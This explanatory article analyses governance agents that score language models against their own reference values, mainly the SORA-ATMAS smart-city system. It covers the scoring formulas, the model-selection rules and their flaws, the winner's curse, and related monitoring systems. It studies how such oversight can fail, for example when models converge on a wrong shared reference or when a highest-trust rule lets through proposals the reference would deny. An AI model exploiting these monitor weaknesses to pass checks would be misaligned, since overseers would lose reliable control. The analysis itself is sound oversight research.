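# Governance agents that score language models against reference values, and the risk of self-referential evaluation

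## What a governance agent does in one round of evaluation

A governance agent is an oversight component in an AI system. It scores the outputs of other models, chooses among them, and can approve, restrict or deny the action they propose. System builders add one when several models feed into consequential decisions, such as rerouting traffic or sending out a fire crew, and nobody has time to read every output. Some governance agents compute their own estimate of the right answer, measure how far each model's answer is from that estimate, pick the closest model, and send the others the size of their error. The fullest published example is *SORA-ATMAS* (Antuley, Siddiqui and colleagues, *Knowledge-Based Systems*, February 2026), which describes a disaster-management system for a smart city, run on a testbed of four computers.

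In the traffic part of that system, for example, a camera covers a 100-metre stretch of road, and an image-recognition model counts 20 vehicles in the frame. Three commercial language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, xAI's Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1) receive the count. Each returns a risk score and a trust score, both between 0 and 1, with a short written explanation. The risk score reflects the state of the road and the service's past failures. The trust score rates how reliable the traffic report is, given its record and the freshness and integrity of its data. The models' scores may differ, so the governance agent, SORA (Security and Operational Response Agent), has to choose which model the city should rely on.

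### From the camera to the decision

The round starts with sensor data. SORA-ATMAS has three "domain agents", one each for weather, traffic and safety. Each agent collects the data and calls the language models for its own domain.

| Domain agent | Sensor data | Perception model | What the language models receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Temperature, rain, humidity, wind and UV readings for Karachi and Islamabad | XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees | One of four labels: normal, rain, heavy rain, heatwave |
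| Traffic | CCTV footage | YOLOv8, an object detector | Number of vehicles per 100 metres, with 15 as the congestion threshold |
| Safety | CCTV footage | YOLO11 "Flare Guard", a fire and smoke detector | Each detection with a confidence of at least 0.5 |

Specialised models handle all the perception, and their errors can enter the round before any language model runs, especially in the fire domain. Antuley and colleagues report that the weather classifier correctly labelled 97.8% of its test records. The vehicle detector reached a mean average precision of 0.975, on a scale from 0 to 1 for finding the right objects in roughly the right place, while the fire detector reached only 0.770.

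Next, the traffic agent fills in a prompt template. Most of the template is fixed text that assigns the model a role, limits its reasoning to the inputs it has received, requests risk and trust "by using given formulae", and requires a reply in a strict machine-readable format with three fields. The rest holds the current values, in this case the count of 20, a timestamp, and two thresholds (0.85 for risk, 0.55 for trust). All three models get a similar structured prompt, which makes their replies directly comparable. With this prompt, the models are partly carrying out a calculation that SORA also does itself.

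SORA runs on a separate machine and goes first in the published order. It receives the raw sensor values from the domain agent, checks the sender's identity and the rules of the domain, and computes its own risk and trust scores, which serve as the reference values. It receives the signed outputs of the three language models only after that, so this round's answers cannot influence the reference values used to score them.

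In an invented example, the reference is 0.86 for risk and 0.64 for trust. The first model returns 0.87 and 0.62, the second 0.80 and 0.74, and the third 0.86 and 0.50. For each model, SORA averages the sizes of the two gaps to get the mean absolute error (MAE), which is 0.015 for the first model, 0.08 for the second and 0.07 for the third. The first model has the lowest MAE. If it also passes an admission gate, a rule that excludes outputs too far from the reference, its scores become the authoritative ones for this round.

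The two losing models get their signed errors, meaning the reference minus their own output. The second model's errors are +0.06 on risk and −0.10 on trust, and the third's are 0 and +0.14. The sign gives the direction of the correction, so the second model should raise its risk value a little and lower its trust value noticeably. SORA feeds these numbers into later prompts, so both models start the next round with their previous errors in the prompt.

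SORA then decides whether to allow the proposed action, such as diverting traffic. It denies the proposal if the sender fails the identity and permission checks, if the proposal breaks a rule of its domain, or if the trust score falls below a threshold. If trust is high enough but risk exceeds its own threshold, SORA restricts the proposal by narrowing its scope, adding monitoring or requiring review by a person. Otherwise it approves the proposal. Antuley and colleagues give 0.60 for trust and 0.70 for risk as representative thresholds. The invented scores of 0.62 for trust and 0.87 for risk both exceed these thresholds, so SORA restricts the diversion.

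The system's policy table calls for rerouting when traffic risk reaches 0.95 and trust is below 0.65. Risk that high always exceeds the restriction threshold, so at this last step SORA can never approve outright a rerouting proposal that meets these conditions. Perhaps that is deliberate, since it is reasonable to want human review before a computer diverts a city's traffic, but the paper does not discuss it.

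Some rules apply across domains. If at least two domain agents report risk above 0.80, SORA triggers a joint response. If the highest risk anywhere in the city exceeds 0.70 and average trust is at least 0.60, SORA escalates to the whole city. If average trust is below 0.60, a person has to confirm the escalation first. SORA then writes its decisions to a blockchain log.

### Why the correction goes through the prompt

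A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that are set by training and determine how the model turns input text into output text. The input text for a particular call is the prompt, which contains instructions, data, and anything else the user supplies. Changing the prompt affects only the calls that include it, whereas changing the weights alters the model's behaviour on every later call.

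A city that uses a commercial model normally rents access through an API, which lets the city's software send text to the provider's servers and get text back. The provider keeps the model's weights. Some providers sell a limited form of retraining, but for most operators the prompt is the only easy way to change the model's behaviour. Antuley and colleagues did not retrain the three language models, and their feedback loop works entirely through "prompt feedback", correction given as text or numbers in the input. They mention open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, only as a possible fallback if a provider throttles traffic or responds slowly.

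A model that scores closer to the reference in the third round than in the first has the same weights but a different prompt. If the operator deleted the correction from the prompt, the model would retain nothing of it. The provider can also replace the weights at any time. Antuley and colleagues list this as a limitation because an update could shift how a model scores risk and trust, and the operator knows little about when updates happen or what they contain. They expect the feedback loop to compensate for some of that drift, but they don't guarantee long-term stability.

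### Reference value, ground truth and judge

A reference value is the number or answer that a governance agent treats as correct when it scores an output. It may or may not match the ground truth, which is what is actually true, as established by measurement, later outcomes, or qualified people who judge independently of the models being evaluated.

A vehicle count can be checked against ground truth because somebody can look at the footage and count. The earlier preprint, *SORA-ATMAS* (2025), describes how people marked the position of each vehicle in traffic video by hand to train and test the detector. (The journal version instead describes the detector as an off-the-shelf model with no retraining.) Those marks are ground truth for the detector but not for any other part of the chain. No roadside instrument measures a risk score such as 0.86, and the authors report no independent measurement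 of risk or trust against which anyone could check SORA's two numbers.

The weather domain shows how easily a standard can look firmer than it is. "Heavy rain" means at least 40 millimetres a day, and "heatwave" means at least 40 °C, or a temperature 5 °C above normal together with strong UV radiation. The classifier's 97.8% accuracy therefore measures agreement with labels that follow the authors' thresholds. These thresholds are sensible and have support in the literature on Pakistan's climate, but they don't establish whether a day of heavy rain flooded any streets, which a disaster agency would presumably care about more.

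SORA-ATMAS takes its reference values from formulas and compares them with a model's risk and trust scores by subtraction. Subtraction can't assess free text, and the comparison leaves out the written explanation, so a model could win the round with good scores and a poor explanation. Another common arrangement is a language-model judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output, usually with a list of criteria and a scale. A judge could assess the explanation, but as a language model itself, it can also make errors.

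Models can move closer to the reference without becoming more accurate. Antuley and colleagues report that the average error fell by about 35% over repeated rounds, but this error is the distance from SORA's own numbers. According to the preprint, SORA and the three language models all receive the same log with the vehicle count. If the detector reports 20 vehicles on a road that really holds 12, which is below the congestion threshold, they all start from the same wrong count. The models can then converge on the reference to the second decimal even though the road is clear.

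The authors acknowledge in their limitations section that the trust and risk scores are proxies for safety, and that their evaluation does not measure real-world effects such as fewer false alarms or a faster emergency response. They also argue that closer agreement with the reference is "a necessary precondition for safe operation", but this holds only if the reference is right. Where it is wrong, a safe system would need at least one model that disagrees with it, and SORA would give that model the worst score of the three and send it a correction.

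### Governance agents without a reference number

Many systems called governance systems never make a numerical comparison of this type. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025), developed at IBM Research, for example, monitors a deployed language model for problems. Before deployment, one agent fills in a questionnaire about the intended use, a second derives a list of risks from the answers, and a person can correct both. After deployment, two monitors run continuously. One uses Granite Guardian, an IBM model that detects risks such as harmful content in prompts and responses. The other looks for drift, meaning prompts that stray from the intended use. If either finds a problem, another agent notifies the user.

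GAF-Guard uses a judge, although it has no rival models to choose from and no signed error to send back. Its drift monitor relies on G-Eval, a method that prompts a language model with criteria and a rubric, in this case a scale on which 0 to 2 means "out of context" and 7 to 10 means "definitely in context". Tirupathi and colleagues measured the monitor's accuracy at 0.86 on synthetic prompts for a software-development setting. When they simply asked a language model whether each prompt was relevant, it called every prompt relevant and so detected no drift.

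To test the whole system, they prepared the correct sequence of steps by hand and had G-Eval grade how well each of 10 recorded runs matched it. The average score was 0.96. Unlike SORA-ATMAS's risk scores, this test had an answer key made by people, but a language model still did the grading.

A third approach relies on written rules. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a small program runs before every call to the language model, fetches the rules that apply to the agent and its current workflow, and places them, with their reasons, at the top of the prompt. SORA-ATMAS also controls the model through the prompt, but its feedback depends on how far the model's last answer was from the reference, whereas these rules depend on the situation. Mistakes are easier to spot in written rules because an official can read a bad rule and object to it, while someone would have to know what the road was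 like to object that a reference of 0.86 should have been 0.40.

SORA also has rule checks for identity, permissions and domain regulations. The numerical comparison sets it apart and is the part that depends on the quality of the reference.

### The age of the models

Antuley and colleagues submitted their preprint on 22 October 2025, so the results describe models of that year. They are slightly inconsistent about the OpenAI model, which is GPT-4.1 nano in the description of the three domain agents and GPT-4 in the description of the reasoning layer. These models differ a good deal in size and cost. Newer models might follow the supplied formulas better at the first attempt, leaving less error for the feedback to remove. The study is mainly evidence about what happens when a system scores models against a reference and returns the error through the prompt, and it provides little evidence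 about what current models can do.

*When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) gives another reason for this caution. It reports tests of a different governance framework on healthcare administration tasks, where whether the framework raised or lowered scores depended on the task. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the framework raised the average score by 0.056 on prior authorization (deciding in advance whether a treatment qualifies for coverage) and lowered it by 0.248 on utilization management, a related type of task. With a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, the full framework lowered the score from 0.431 to 0.393, while a single added sentence telling the model to verify its actions raised it to 0.590.

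## How the reference values are computed

SORA computes its two reference values with six formulas, Definitions 1 to 6 in *SORA-ATMAS*. A reader who knew the parameters could check the result with a calculator. However, the journal version leaves out an important parameter, and the 2025 preprint has different values for two others.

### Definitions 1 to 4: risk

Definition 1 is environmental risk, E, which depends on the current state of the weather, the road or the camera feed. It has three versions:

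- For continuous readings such as temperature and wind speed, E is the share of readings that lie further from their expected value than a set tolerance. In symbols, E = (1/n) Σ I(|x − μ| > θ), where n is the number of readings, x is a reading, μ its expected value and θ the tolerance. I(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.
- For capacity, which includes traffic, E = I(load > threshold).
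- For hazards such as fire, E = I(hazard events ≥ 1).

In the traffic version, the value doesn't depend on how far the load exceeds the threshold. Roads with 16 and 60 vehicles per 100 metres both get a 1, while a road with exactly 15 gets a 0. In the fire version, detections at 0.55 and 0.99 confidence both produce a 1 because the formula has no term for confidence, although Antuley and colleagues write that the detector's confidence "directly elevates" environmental risk. They also define E in terms of "verified" hazard events, but the only verification they describe is that the detector's confidence reaches 0.5.

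Definition 2 is history-reputation trust, H, a running average of how well the service has performed. It starts at 0.5, and then:

H(new) = δ × H(old) + (1 − δ) × (0.7 × O + 0.3 × P)

The forgetting factor δ, typically between 0.8 and 0.9, determines how much of the old value each update keeps. O is the outcome of the latest interaction, 1 for success and 0 for failure. P is the service's reputation among its peers, which also starts at 0.5. With δ at 0.85 and P at 0.5, one success raises H from 0.5 to about 0.55, and one failure lowers it to about 0.45.

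Peer reputation comes from feedback by other agents. Each peer reports a 0 or a 1 (f) and has a credibility (c) between 0 and 1. P is the share of all credibility that belongs to peers who agree with the consensus (f*):

P = Σ c × I(f = f*) / Σ c

Taken literally, this makes P equal to 1 when every peer reports a 0, because the consensus is then 0 and everyone agrees with it. The paper doesn't define the two feedback values, but if 0 means a bad report, a service that all its peers report as bad would have a perfect reputation. The code may well handle this case differently.

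Definition 3 converts the record into service risk, S:

S = 1 − H(old)

This uses H from the previous update, so a failure reaches the risk score one update late. Definition 4 then combines the two kinds of risk into overall risk, R:

R = λ × E + (1 − λ) × S

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the domain. R therefore depends on both the state of the road and the record of the service that reports on it. With λ at 0.7, the same congestion gives a risk of 0.70 if the traffic service has a perfect record and 1.00 if it has always failed.

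### Definitions 5 and 6: trust

Definition 5 is contextual trust, C. It starts from a base value and falls when the data are stale, a sensor is faulty or a message breaks protocol:

C = min(base × M₁^w₁ × M₂^w₂ × …, 1)

Antuley and colleagues use 0.7 as a representative base. Each M rates one condition from 0 to 1, and the exponents w are importance weights that add up to 1. Because the formula multiplies the ratings, one serious fault can make the whole score low. If sensor integrity is 0 and its weight is above 0, C is 0 however fresh the data are. No M exceeds 1, so C never exceeds the base of 0.7, and the cap at 1 has no effect.

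Definition 6, overall trust, T, is a weighted average of the record and the context:

T = (0.5 − 0.2R) × H + (0.5 + 0.2R) × C

At zero risk, history and context count equally. At a risk of 1, history has a weight of 0.3 and context 0.7, so that current conditions matter more when the situation is dangerous. With a base of 0.7, T cannot exceed 0.85, which is the score for a service with a flawless record and flawless data at zero risk.

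### A traffic case

As an illustration, suppose that a traffic service is in its first round, its data are perfect, and the detector counts 20 vehicles.

1. The count of 20 exceeds the threshold of 15, so E = 1.
2. The service has no record yet, so H = 0.5 and S = 0.5.
3. With an assumed λ of 0.7, R = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.
4. Every M is 1, so C = 0.7.
5. The weights for trust are 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.33 and 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.67, so T = 0.33 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.7 = 0.634.

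The reference is then 0.85 for risk and 0.634 for trust. At a count of 15, E would be 0, and the reference would be 0.15 for risk and 0.606 for trust. So at the threshold, one miscounted van can change the risk by 0.70. The van also raises trust slightly, because higher risk shifts weight from the record (0.5) to the context (0.7), even though the traffic report is no more reliable.

### Which weights the authors used

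The journal version gives no number for λ. Antuley and colleagues write only that it should be higher where the environment matters most, as in public safety, and lower where the reliability of the service does. The preprint lists typical settings of 0.6 for the environment, 0.7 for mobility and utilities, and 0.8 for safety and health.

The experimental results fit these settings. Traffic risk stayed at about 0.85, which is what the formula gives for a congested road with λ at 0.7 and service risk at 0.5. In the fire tests, risk fell to about 0.1 in the low-risk phase, which matches 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5. Other combinations could produce the same numbers, but the simplest explanation is that the experiments used the preprint's weights and that service risk stayed close to its starting value. If so, the record of outcomes and the opinions of peers had hardly any influence on the risk reference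 in these tests.

The weights for outcomes and peers are less certain. They are 0.7 and 0.3 in the journal version but 0.5 each in the preprint, which also fixes the forgetting factor at 0.85. Both versions report the same error averages and significance tests, so the weights probably changed without a new run of the experiments. The change makes little difference to H at first (after one success, H is 0.553 with the journal's weights and 0.538 with the preprint's).

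The choice of λ matters more. The inputs in this table are those of the traffic case, and only λ changes.

| λ | Risk | Trust | Policy thresholds that the risk reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.630 | Restriction (above 0.70) |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.632 | Restriction |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.634 | Restriction; counts towards a joint response (above 0.80) |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.636 | Restriction; counts towards a joint response |
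| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.638 | All of these, and rerouting (0.95 or more) |

A language model that assumed a λ of 0.9 while SORA used 0.7 would therefore get a risk error of 0.10, even though both had the same road and the same count.

Some of the system's rules work poorly with the published parameters. Antuley and colleagues give a sample weather reading of 41.2 °C, 48.6 millimetres of rain, 72% humidity, a wind of 6.3 metres per second and a UV index of 9.1, which they describe as extreme heat with heavy precipitation. They don't publish the tolerances, but if temperature, rain and UV are abnormal and the other two readings are not, E is 3/5. With λ at 0.6 and service risk at 0.5, overall risk is then 0.56. Flood and heatwave advisories require a risk above 0.60, so the city would issue no warning.

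The rerouting rule requires a risk of at least 0.95. With λ at 0.7, a congested road reaches this only if service risk is at least 0.83, meaning the traffic service has a very poor record. But a record that poor also limits the reference trust to 0.59, and SORA denies any proposal with a trust score below 0.60.

The rule for sending out a fire crew is even stricter, requiring a risk of at least 0.95 and trust above 0.65. With λ at 0.8, the formulas allow trust of at most about 0.61 at such a risk. SORA's own reference can therefore never satisfy this rule, and a crew would go out under it only if the selected language model's scores differed from the reference. The paper describes the parameters as configurable, and setting λ to 0.9 for fire would make it possible to satisfy the rule. But the paper doesn't mention the problem, and a city would probably discover it only by doing this arithmetic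 or during a fire.

### What goes into the two scores

The inputs to the six formulas are of very different kinds.

| Kind of input | Examples | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Temperature, rainfall and wind readings; message timestamps; integrity checks | Environmental risk for weather; contextual trust |
| Output of another model | Vehicle count from YOLOv8; fire detections from YOLO11; possibly the weather label from XGBoost | Environmental risk |
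| Policy choice | The threshold of 15 vehicles; tolerances; λ; the forgetting factor; the base of 0.7; starting values of 0.5 | All six formulas |
| Peer opinion | Feedback of 0 or 1 from other agents; their credibility | History-reputation trust, and through it both final scores |
| Unclear | The outcome term, O | History-reputation trust, and through it both final scores |

XGBoost's role is unclear because Definition 1 counts abnormal readings and does not require a weather label. Antuley and colleagues write that the labels directly influence the estimate of environmental risk, but give no formula for it.

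In the traffic case, the only input that reflects the road is a detector's count of 20, which determines E. The other inputs to the 0.85 are λ and a starting value. The 0.634 is an average of 0.5 and 0.7, two numbers that the paper sets in advance. The paper says that historical incident data could help calibrate the weights, but it reports no such calibration.

The outcome term could be the most valuable of these inputs, depending on who records it. If a traffic officer noted after each report whether the jam was real, O would bring some ground truth into every later reference. If SORA instead recorded a success whenever an agent's scores came close to the reference, H would partly measure agreement with earlier references. Antuley and colleagues define O only as the outcome of the most recent interaction. They don't say who records it or what counts as a success, so it is unclear from the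 paper whether real outcomes affect the reference at all.

### Whether SORA does its own calculation

The published descriptions differ on who computes what. In the workflow described earlier, SORA computes the reference. In the pseudocode that Antuley and colleagues give for the same process, the domain agent computes all six quantities and forwards its risk and trust scores to SORA, which never computes a reference. SORA admits the agent's scores if they are "consistent" within a tolerance, but the pseudocode doesn't specify what they must be consistent with. The language models also compute the components.

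The workflow account is more specific and matches the paper's definition of the error, so SORA probably does a separate calculation. That calculation is separate only in a limited sense, because it applies the same definitions to data from the same agents. It also needs H, which no sensor supplies. SORA's central repository stores the trust and risk histories and sends historical data back to the agents, so SORA and the agents may well start from the same H.

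The language models may not have enough information to calculate H. Their prompt includes an instruction to use "given formulae", but the printed template contains no formulas, and the sample values include no earlier trust score, outcome or peer feedback. The template may have been shortened for publication. If it wasn't, a model would have to guess H, and part of its trust error would come from missing information rather than poor reasoning.

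### Risk and trust as definitions

No instrument measures risk, and a risk of 0.85 is a weighted sum whose value depends on the weights. It isn't an 85% probability of a jam or an accident, which the city could check against what happens on the road over many days. The reference is therefore partly a definition of risk and trust, and a different definition would be just as hard to refute.

Other systems do define trust differently. *SGTO-MAS* (2026), a security method for groups of language-model agents, also keeps a running average, but with different contents:

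new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × (compliance − penalty)

Here λ is a smoothing factor. Compliance includes following policy and using only permitted tools. The penalty is a weighted sum of hallucinations, unsafe tool use, data leaks and susceptibility to malicious instructions. A further correction keeps agents with few recorded interactions from getting too much trust. In this system, risky behaviour directly lowers trust, whereas in the traffic case above, a rise in risk from 0.15 to 0.85 increased trust.

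*To trust or not to trust* (2025) scores each message between agents on six dimensions of trust. It trains its scoring models on a dataset of trust violations, using as input a language model's attention patterns, the weights that determine how strongly the model connects different parts of a text. The scores can at least be compared with the examples in that dataset. But a trust score of 0.6 means something different in each of the three systems, and no measurement could show which meaning is right.

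One defence of SORA-ATMAS is that a city is entitled to decide what it means by risk. On this view, the formulas express a policy, and a model's error measures how far it departs from that policy. This fits the paper's stated aim, which Antuley and colleagues often describe as "policy-aligned" output. But if the formula is correct by definition, it isn't obvious why the city should use three language models to estimate a number that SORA has already calculated. Antuley and colleagues say the models contribute contextual interpretation and reduce the bias of any single model. That would be a good reason to consult them, but the scoring penalises any interpretation that departs from the formula. A forecast of a specific event, such as a jam within 30 minutes, would avoid this difficulty because it could be checked against what happened on the road.

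### Other sources of a reference

A governance agent could take its reference from many other places. They are listed here roughly in order of independence from the models under evaluation, starting with the most independent:

- Later outcomes. The city waits and checks whether the jam or the fire happened. The answer comes too late for the decision at hand, and the city's response can change it, since diverting traffic may prevent the very jam that a model predicted.
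- Human labels. Qualified people look at the footage and judge it themselves. This is slow and expensive, and the labels lose some of their independence if people see the models' answers first.
- Simulation. In a simulated city, the operators know the true state of every road because they set it. The reference is then only as realistic as the simulator. Antuley and colleagues propose tests on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a city, as future work, mainly to find out how well their system scales.
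- A different model. A model from another developer makes its own estimate. It has no stake in the candidates' answers, but it may have learned from much of the same text and make similar mistakes.
- A consensus of models. The reference is the average or majority answer of several models, often the candidates themselves. Each candidate then helps to set the standard for its own score.
- The candidate's own answer. A model checks its output against an answer that it also produced, so a consistent mistake produces no error at all.

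SORA's formula is more independent than a consensus of the candidates, but it is only partly independent. Peer reputation brings a form of consensus into the history score, and SORA uses the same vehicle count as the language models. The reference would be considerably more independent if someone outside the system recorded the outcome term.

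## How outputs are scored and a model is selected

SORA scores each language model's answer by its mean absolute error (MAE):

MAE = ½ × (|model risk − reference risk| + |model trust − reference trust|)

The lowest MAE wins, provided that the model also passes the admission gate, which has three conditions in *SORA-ATMAS*:

- The model's risk score is within 0.07 of the reference.
- Its trust score is within 0.05 of the reference.
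- Its trust score is at least 0.60 for weather, 0.55 for traffic or 0.65 for fire.

An admitted model therefore has an MAE of at most 0.06, but a low MAE doesn't guarantee admission. A model that matches the reference on trust and misses risk by 0.08 has an MAE of only 0.04 and still fails.

### When an exact answer fails the gate

The trust floor applies to the model's trust score itself, whatever the reference is. Suppose a new fire service with perfect data reports a fire. With the preprint's weight of 0.8 for the environment, the formulas give a reference of 0.90 for risk and 0.636 for trust. A model that returns exactly these numbers fails because 0.636 is below the fire floor of 0.65, while a model that returns 0.67 for trust passes. The problem mainly affects new services and services with poor records or faulty data, since one recorded success would lift the reference in this example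 to 0.653.

If no model passes, the policy table allows a fallback for fire only. Among the models that meet the trust floor, SORA selects the one whose trust score is nearest to the reference. If none meets the floor, it selects the nearest overall. The exception for fire is reasonable because a city can't wait for three models to agree while a building burns. But the fallback can favour a bad answer. Early in the fire test, trust was below 0.2. If the reference is that low, a model that meets the floor has overstated trust by at least 0.45, yet SORA selects it over a model that is nearly right. Antuley and colleagues report that the fallback selected DeepSeek in the first iteration despite its higher MAE.

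The table lists no fallback for weather or traffic, and the paper doesn't explain what the city does when every model fails in those domains. The results section, however, describes the fallback without limiting it to fire.

### From scores to a decision

SORA then applies its decision thresholds of 0.60 for trust and 0.70 for risk to the winner's scores. The traffic floor of 0.55 is below the trust threshold, so a model can win a traffic round with a trust score of 0.57, but SORA will then deny the proposal.

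The pseudocode for the full enforcement process is stricter and also restricts any proposal with trust below 0.70. Because contextual trust is capped at 0.7, overall trust can reach 0.70 only if the service's record is at least that good. A service that starts at 0.5, with a forgetting factor of 0.85 and neutral peer reputation, needs six successes in a row to reach that level. Until then, SORA wouldn't approve any of its proposals outright if the model's scores matched the reference.

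Antuley and colleagues also write that disaster-related actions start when risk is at least 0.70 and trust is at most 0.60. SORA denies proposals in almost exactly this range.

### Lowest error or highest trust

The paper contains two different selection rules. In the equations and workflow description, the admitted model with the lowest MAE wins, but in the policy table and pseudocode, the admitted model with the highest trust score wins. Under the second rule, trust scores within 0.01 of each other count as a tie, and the model with the closest risk score wins.

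The two rules can disagree, as in this invented traffic round with a reference of 0.85 for risk and 0.63 for trust:

| Model | Risk | Trust | MAE | Passes the gate? | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.04 | Yes | Lowest MAE |
| B | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.05 | Yes | Highest trust |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.16 | No | Neither rule |

SORA restricts the proposal whether A or B wins, but the choice still matters. A joint response across domains requires a risk above 0.80, so B's risk of 0.91 counts towards one and A's does not. If A had returned 0.59 for trust, it would still have had the lowest MAE, and SORA would have denied the proposal. Under the highest-trust rule, B would have won and SORA would have restricted the proposal.

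The highest-trust rule also favors models that overestimate trust. Suppose the reference trust is 0.59, which calls for a denial, and three traffic models match the reference on risk but miss on trust by random amounts of up to 0.04 in either direction. The highest of the three trust scores averages 0.61 and is 0.60 or more in about 76% of rounds, so SORA would let through most of the proposals that its own reference would deny. With the lowest-MAE rule, it would let them through in about 21% of rounds.

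It isn't clear which rule the experiments used. The results section lists low MAE and the policy table as "joint criteria", but the table contains the other rule. The table also includes an instruction for the traffic agent to use the model closest to the reference. An auditor would need to see the code to settle this, which is a strange omission for a system whose main selling point is auditability.

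### What equal weighting hides

The MAE gives risk and trust equal weight and ignores the direction of each error. Suppose the reference risk is 0.72, and two models both match the reference trust of 0.65. One returns a risk of 0.69 and the other 0.75. Both have an MAE of 0.015, but SORA approves the proposal if the first model is selected and restricts it if the second is. A city more concerned about missed fires than false alarms could give double weight to errors that understate risk, but the published formula has no such option.

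Equal weights also don't give the two scores equal influence on the outcome. In the traffic tests, the models' risk errors were close to zero, so trust decided which model was selected. Environmental risk is easy to get right because a model only has to compare the vehicle count with the threshold. Trust depends on the service's record, which the printed prompt doesn't supply. The traffic tests may therefore have favored whichever model guessed that record best.

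Antuley and colleagues compare the average error of always using GPT with that of an "oracle", which represents the best possible selection.

| Domain | Always GPT | Oracle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.00445 | 0.0039 | 0.00055 |
| Traffic | 0.08685 | 0.0072 | 0.07965 |
| Fire | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0 |

Selecting among models could barely improve on GPT in weather and could not improve on it in fire, but it made a large difference in traffic. If nearly all of GPT's traffic error came from trust, its trust scores were off by about 0.17, more than three times the gate's limit. But Grok had the lowest traffic error in all three iterations, so a city could probably have got most of the benefit by choosing Grok once and keeping it. The fire figures are hard to reconcile with the text, where DeepSeek is the model with the lowest trust error by the last iteration.

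### Selection on chance

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so part of its error in any interval is due to chance. SORA compares the models in each interval, and its selection rules don't use results from earlier intervals. It uses a 15-minute cooldown and a margin of 0.05 to stop alerts from repeatedly switching on and off, but the paper describes no similar protection for model selection.

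Suppose three models are equally good. In each round, each model's MAE is 0.010, 0.025 or 0.040, with equal probability and independently of the others, so every model has a true average of 0.025. The lowest of the three values is 0.010 in 19 of the 27 possible combinations, 0.025 in seven, and 0.040 in one, so the winner's MAE averages 0.015. That is 40% lower than its true average, and its expected MAE in the next round is still 0.025. If SORA breaks ties at random, the same model will win three rounds in a row about one time in nine, and an official could easily conclude that it is better than the others.

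Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when the selector picks the best of several measured scores:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the candidates. κ grows with the number of candidates. If the scores follow a bell curve, it is about 0.85 for three candidates and 1.54 for ten. h² is 0 when the candidates are equally good, so the winner's whole lead is luck, and 1 when measurement is perfect, so there is no overstatement.

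An acceptance test can have the same effect even with a single candidate. The paper considers a change that makes a system worse by an amount e, measured with random error of typical size e. The change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement overstates its value by 1.53e on average, so it appears to bring a gain of about 0.53e. SORA's gate is a test of this kind, so a model's record over the rounds it passed will look better than its record over all rounds.

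The effect is noticeable even with hundreds of test cases. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a leaderboard of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was overstated by 0.9 percentage points, giving a corrected score of 78.3%. The leaderboard's top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. The data could not determine the order of the 13 models in the leading group.

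Xu and colleagues checked their correction by ranking models on one half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. On average across their benchmarks, it reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. SORA chooses a model using one case, but Xu and colleagues show that, among closely matched models, the overstatement of the winner's score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires four times as many.

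How much this matters depends on what the city does with the result. A leaderboard score is a forecast of how a model will do on other tasks. SORA has a reference for the case at hand, and the winning answer is the closest to it even if the model was lucky. If the reference is right, choosing afresh each time is a good way to pick an answer. But it is misleading to treat the wins as evidence about the models, as Antuley and colleagues do when they conclude that Grok suits traffic and DeepSeek suits weather and safety. Each iteration had only 20 requests per domain, and they tested whether each model's error fell over time but report no test of whether one model was better than another. Grok's lead in traffic is probably real, because the differences there are large, but I would not award a contract based on the weather result.

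### Belief-guided routing

A selector can instead use accumulated evidence about each agent to decide which one to call next. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Agentic AI*, describe a controller called REDEREF that does this. For each agent, it keeps a probability distribution over how likely a call to that agent is to improve the current answer. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, which both start at 1. α rises by 1 when a judge rates the result a success, and β rises by 1 when the judge rates it a failure. The distribution's mean is α / (α + β).

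To choose an agent, the controller draws one random number from each agent's distribution and calls the agent with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. An agent with eight successes and two failures has a distribution with a mean of 0.75. A new agent's distribution has a mean of 0.5, but it is wide enough to produce the higher of the two draws a quarter of the time. New agents therefore still get called, and one lucky verdict doesn't determine which agent is chosen from then on. After a failure, the controller also excludes the agent for a few rounds, rewrites the query using the judge's criticism, and tries another agent.

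Hosseini and colleagues tested REDEREF with 16 agents, six of them specialists with their own knowledge bases, on tasks that no single agent could solve. They compared it with an otherwise identical system that chose agents at random. Both systems succeeded on more than 96% of tasks, but REDEREF used 28% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), made 17% fewer agent calls, and reached a successful answer in 19% less time.

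Some other results are more modest. The number of agents tried per task fell by about 8%, from 11.54 to 10.67. Over 55 electrical-engineering tasks, the average belief in the relevant expert rose from 0.50 to 0.84, but the controller still took 6.86 rounds on average to reach that expert, down from 8.11. Trying 16 agents in random order would take 8.5 rounds on average.

According to the abstract, the system adapts gracefully when an agent or the judge degrades, but the experiment tested only a degraded agent. After 50 tasks, the researchers replaced the biology agent's answers with poor ones. The average belief in that agent fell from 0.35 to 0.23, it stopped contributing to final answers, and the average quality score fell from 84.5 to 81.8.

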